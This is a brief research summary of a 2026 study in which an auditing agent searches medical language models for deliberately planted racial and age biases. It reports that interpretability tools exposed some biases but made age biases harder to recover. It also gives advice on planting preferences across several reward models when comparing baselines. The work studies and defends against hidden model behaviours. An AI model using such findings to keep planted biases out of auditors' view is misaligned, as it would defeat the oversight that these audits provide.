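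In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looks for biases planted in medical language models. Tools that examine a model's internals helped to uncover racial biases, but one of them made age biases harder to recover. The amount of planted bias the tools revealed also varied with how well the model had kept its original chat ability or performed on medical questions. An experiment on baselines should therefore plant each preference in several reward models trained in different ways. Otherwise, a baseline might win because of how the experimenters planted the preferences.
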